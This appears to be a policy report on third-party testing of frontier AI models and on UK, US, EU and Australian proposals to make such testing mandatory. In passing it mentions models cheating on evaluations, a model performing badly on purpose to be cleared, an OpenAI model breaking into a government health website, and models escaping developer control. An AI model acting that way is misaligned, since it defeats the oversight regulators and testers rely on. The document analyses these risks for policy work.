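Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change the model the most dangerous form of access overall. It is also one of the most useful. AISI asks for permission to fine-tune models so that testers can see what a model would do if somebody trained its refusals away. Even black-box access carries some risk, since someone could train an imitation of the model on a very large number of its answers.

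The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements of how often such harm occurs. The paper covers only closed models and private testers, so its ratings may not apply to AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. Google supported the project and has an interest in how much access outsiders get, although the paper argues for secure access and against blanket restrictions.

Many of the proposed protections are ordinary security measures, such as passwords that expire automatically, background checks, and secure computers from which testers cannot copy the weights. These need not make a test less thorough. Monitoring is harder to reconcile with good testing. The paper recommends that developers and testers record and review test sessions, and that developers look for suspicious patterns in the questions. But testers do not want developers to keep their questions, and the Code forbids this without permission.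 As a compromise, the developer could record who connected, when, and how much data they moved, while an independent party held the questions and answers.

### What would make a result trustworthy

Testers need enough time to prepare the test, run it and read the records. The Code's 20 business days are a useful starting point, but a developer could use most of them to run the test and leave too few to check the records for cheating.

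Strong elicitation should include a large token allowance, and a report should show how the score changed as the allowance grew. If the score was still rising at the largest allowance tested, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability, and nobody should use it to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

A second team should be able to repeat the most important tests, or at least read the first team's full records. AISI and CAISI have tested models jointly, which shows that two teams can share the work. The Code's outside evaluators partly meet this need, but the company chooses them. The AI Office could provide a more independent check by repeating a test itself, if it had the staff.

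Testers can publish their methods without revealing the test questions. Readers need to know which version the testers examined, which safeguards were on, how many attempts the model made and how the testers counted cheating. A single figure would have hidden the disagreement among METR's three estimates. But OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood that the company was checking only for confidential information, and reports that the review changed no conclusions. OpenAI still had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A law or a voluntary agreement could remove this problem by letting evaluators publish their conclusions after removing trade secrets and dangerous details.

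Finally, the developer and the testers should agree in advance which changes will require a new test. A new tool or a large increase in the model's token allowance could count, even without further training. The Code requires a new assessment before some changes, but no published term of CAISI's agreements requires a developer to submit a changed model for retesting.

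## Should testing be made mandatory?

"Mandatory testing" can mean that a developer must test its own model, let outsiders test it, or wait for an authority's approval before releasing it. The EU already requires providers of models with systemic risk to test them. In the UK, the US and Australia, the debate is mostly about whether governments should be able to require outside tests and block releases. People who support one of these requirements often oppose another. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wants a federal law on frontier models but objects to licensing them.

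### The case for keeping it voluntary

Governments can set up voluntary testing quickly. AISI was testing unreleased models about three months after it opened, whereas the Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. But this speed is a better reason to start with voluntary tests than to keep them voluntary, because a law can build on institutes that already exist.

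Companies that volunteer may also show testers more than a law could make them show. Developers have given AISI details of their safeguards and versions of their models without the usual refusals. A company facing a regulator that could fine it might involve its lawyers in every conversation. Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI proposed a partial remedy, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). When the law requires a company to tell certain authorities about possible unauthorised activity, regulators could not use that information to impose penalties, although they could still investigate independently. This rule would protect honest reporting, but it could not make engineers as helpful to an inspector as to a research partner.

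A third argument is that testing methods are too immature to fix in law. Models quickly solved AISI's hardened cyber range, which supports this argument. But a legislature can require testing and leave the methods to a body that updates them, much as the EU does with its Code of Practice. Uncertain results are a bigger problem if the law attaches consequences to them. An authority could block a harmless model because of a faulty test, or clear a dangerous one that performed badly on purpose.

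Opponents of regulation also point to its cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing a few frontier models.

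Public testing is relatively inexpensive. The British government announced an extra £120 million for AISI in October, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But money alone cannot quickly produce more qualified evaluators, and a testing mandate that covered many companies at once could force existing evaluators to rush.

The most serious objection is political, because an authority that can withhold consent can use that power to favour some companies and punish others. President Trump's June order rules out mandatory preclearance, and his administration has resisted much lighter duties. In February a White House office told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, which died in the state Senate, contained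 no licensing scheme but would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days.

In comments collected in thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, Ball said the June order, despite its wording, was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He objected that researchers without security clearances would not know whether the rules applied to their own models, and he asked what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. Security flaws can take far less time to fix, as they did with ChatGPT Agent, but nobody has shown that a month is enough to deal with a model whose abilities are themselves dangerous.

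The events of June 2026 weaken the political argument for voluntary testing. The US government suspended Fable 5 and restricted GPT-5.6 without any law on testing, so keeping testing voluntary did not keep politics out of releases. Neil Chilson, another critic whom thezvi quotes, points out that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether the review covers a model, or for the government's advice on which partners may receive it. He warned that such gaps could help officials "pick winners and losers". A statute could set those deadlines and let companies appeal. But it could also give a hostile administration more power over companies than it has now, so the statute's limits on officials would be as important as the powers it gives them.

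### The case for a legal duty

A voluntary system covers only the developers that agree to it. CAISI has announced agreements with five, not including Meta or DeepSeek. A legal duty would also cover companies that refuse to volunteer, and a company with something to hide is more likely to refuse.

The duty would still be hard to enforce on foreign developers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, points out that most of the leading developers are in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction. A government can fine a company that sells in its market, but people there can download an open model from abroad whether or not anyone has tested it.

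Testers also need to know that they will have access to the next model. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan defended the voluntary system to Parliament on 8 July, arguing that AISI already had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not rule out legislation (eWeek). Less than eight weeks later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. A statutory right of access would have let the institute insist on testing the model before release, unless an American order barred Anthropic from sharing it abroad.

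Common rules would also put competitors on more equal terms. Testing takes time, and a company that delays a launch may lose customers to one that does not. Anthropic used similar reasoning when it dropped its pledge to pause. Requiring every competitor to test removes most of this disadvantage, which helps explain why some developers want a requirement. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

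Large developers have other reasons to want a federal law. Compliance costs burden smaller rivals more, and one national law could replace stricter state laws. Exempting small companies reduces the burden on them but again leaves some developers uncovered.

The final argument is that governments will sometimes stop a release anyway, and should have a lawful way to do it. Even while protesting against the suspension of Fable 5, Anthropic supported such a power, provided the process was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

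By October the company was showing members of Congress a draft bill that went into detail. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico report, describes how it would work:

- Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay them, but not according to the result.
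- An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.
- The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.
- The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

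Under this bill, officials would probably have had to prove their case against Fable 5 to a judge. That would make it harder to suspend a model for political reasons, and slower to suspend one in an emergency. The bill's standard would also be hard to meet, because testers can sometimes show before release that a model has a dangerous ability, but will seldom be able to show that a disaster is imminent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bipartisan bill in the House.

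### What chemical plants show about voluntary programmes

The chemical industry is a test case for self-regulation. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that it made a condition of membership. In the programme's first decade, members reported on their own progress, and the association did not penalise those that fell short.

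Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared about 3,600 facilities at some 1,500 firms inside and outside the programme from 1987 to 1996. Their data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which American plants must report their releases of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry.

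They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and members appeared to improve more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their industry were also more likely to join. The study was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) reached a similar result with data up to 2001, estimating that plants whose owners took part raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

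The comparison fits the Seoul commitments and the White House Accord fairly well, because companies agreed to no penalty for breaking those promises. But the Accord adds external auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in the years King and Lenox studied. The comparison is weaker for AISI's work, because outsiders test the model itself instead of relying on the company's account. Frontier developers are also few, so each is easier to watch than a chemical firm among hundreds.

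King and Lenox could do their study only because a law required both members and non-members to report their pollution. AI has no equivalent register of incidents, so nobody can compare developers that volunteer for testing with those that don't in the same way. That is a reason to make incident reporting compulsory even if testing remains voluntary.

### What aircraft certification shows about compulsory ones

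Aviation rules are much stricter. An airline cannot fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, has certified the design. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf, partly because it could not hire enough engineers to do it all.

The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of delegating safety certification to the manufacturer. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2021 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push its nose down automatically. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but key FAA engineers did not fully understand the change. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings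 contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

EU providers also do most of their own testing, choose their outside evaluators and report to the AI Office, which has about 40 AI safety staff. A provider might improve a model late in development, as Boeing did with MCAS, and give the AI Office too little information to see why the change mattered. The AI Office is in a weaker position than the FAA was, because a provider can release a model without the office's consent.

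Aircraft engineers have decades of accident data and agreed standards, whereas AI testers still disagree about how to score a model that cheats. Regulators can ground every aircraft of a type, but they cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. The two 737 MAX crashes are evidence that a regulator must know enough to challenge the manufacturer's own tests. They are not evidence that compulsory certification fails, since airline travel under it is very safe overall. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated staff but did not abolish delegation.

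### Britain: an amendment and a proposed bill

In December 2026 the UK still had no law requiring developers to let anyone test a frontier model. On 12 October the government promised to look at stronger protections, including ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses, but left the details for later (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, told ITPro that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). She added that incident reporting might apply only to victims, such as hospitals and utilities, and not to AI companies.

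A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. MPs have since debated the clause, which, according to Miller's *Cyber security*, lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Reporting near misses would remain voluntary.

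Commentators disagree about how broad the clause is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thinks it gives very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Miller, whose company HelmGuard deploys AI agents, thinks it does very little to address the problem, and reports that the minister could not immediately give an MP an example of what it would cover. The secondary legislation may settle this disagreement. On Miller's reading, the clause would let the government find out what went wrong after an attack, which it now often learns only if the company chooses to tell it. AISI would still have no right to test a model before release, and ministers would have no power to block the release.

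Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that any reporting duty should come with monitoring of agents while they work, because companies often fail to notice what their agents do. His company may benefit from such a rule.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go much further. In its report of 18 November it called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* article, the bill would create a regulator separate from AISI. This regulator could:

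- require independent verification of developers' safety claims;
- pause high-risk training and testing;
- delay or prohibit a release;
- suspend a service whose risks the company could not control.

Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Because AISI would not be the enforcer, it could go on working with developers as a partner, which addresses part of the argument about cooperation. The bill would close the gaps in access, incident reporting and power to stop a release. It could not guarantee access to a model that the US government wanted to keep within the US, and it would give ministers the control over releases that opponents of licensing fear.

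For now it is only a recommendation. The government normally replies to such reports within two months, which would be by mid-January 2027. In November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that AISI had warned him that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it (Lynch and Corbett, in *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*). He hopes to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek international agreement on swift incident reports and independent checks. Such an agreement could help with models developed abroad, but only if the US and China joined.

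### The bills in Congress

Congress has several bipartisan proposals but had passed none by late November, as Tam notes. The most developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. According to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026), its duties would grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department.

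The bill would also let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order against a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The order could suspend development and internal use as well as release, so it could apply during the months when a company's staff use a model before customers do. No American law on AI now provides this power.

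Trahan has since been rewriting the bill. Section 9(b) of the original would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast reports that on 19 November she published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would require audits of AI that improves itself, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

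In September, Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, in Deccan Chronicle, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Stan (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026) reports that the draft bill would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws.

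The main proposals would close different gaps:

| Proposal | Outside check | Power to stop a model | Gap it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private auditors for the largest developers | Emergency order by the commerce secretary | Smaller developers need no auditor; the risk must be imminent |
| Senate duty of care | Commerce secretary can demand proof of reasonable steps | Yes | The developer would supply the proof; state duties would lapse |
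| American AI Security Act | NSA tests for 30 days, with a possible 30 more | Developers must generally follow the NSA's recommendations before release | A model can go out untested if the NSA misses its deadline |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | A judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Serious harm below the high threshold |

Of the four proposals, the American AI Security Act, Gottheimer and Lawler's November bill, comes closest to the licensing that Ball opposes. It is also the only one that would guarantee government testers access to every covered model before release. The FRONTIER Act relies on private auditors instead. According to thezvi, Trahan argues that the federal government cannot verify every model itself and should not try. Under that act, CAISI's access would presumably still depend on its agreements with developers.

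Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then hold both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. This falls short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and Trump has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, is likely to influence any new bill, and her principles for AI law include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

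### Australia's planned law

Australia has committed to compulsory outside evaluation but has not published a bill. The government announced the commitment on 10 November, after reviewing how an OpenAI model broke into a government health website in June. When OpenAI finally reported the incident, it wrote to a general email address that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

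Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties that frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have: security controls throughout development and deployment, management of serious risks, independent evaluation, rapid notification of incidents, published safety frameworks, and compliance with updated standards. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would provide expertise.

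The plan would require developers to report incidents quickly to the Australian government, which would close the gap that the health website incident exposed. None of the six duties requires a company to wait for approval before release. The government has not said which companies the law will cover, how quickly they must report an incident or when the law will start. It has accepted its review's recommendations, which include a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm (Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*).

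The 46 recommendations in the parliamentary inquiry's final report include embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, according to Piper Alderman. Companies that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes, so Australia wouldn't have to repeat every test. But most of those institutes rely on developers' consent. If Australia relied on AISI to test a model trained in California, the developer or the US government could still block the compulsory evaluation by refusing to give AISI access to the model.
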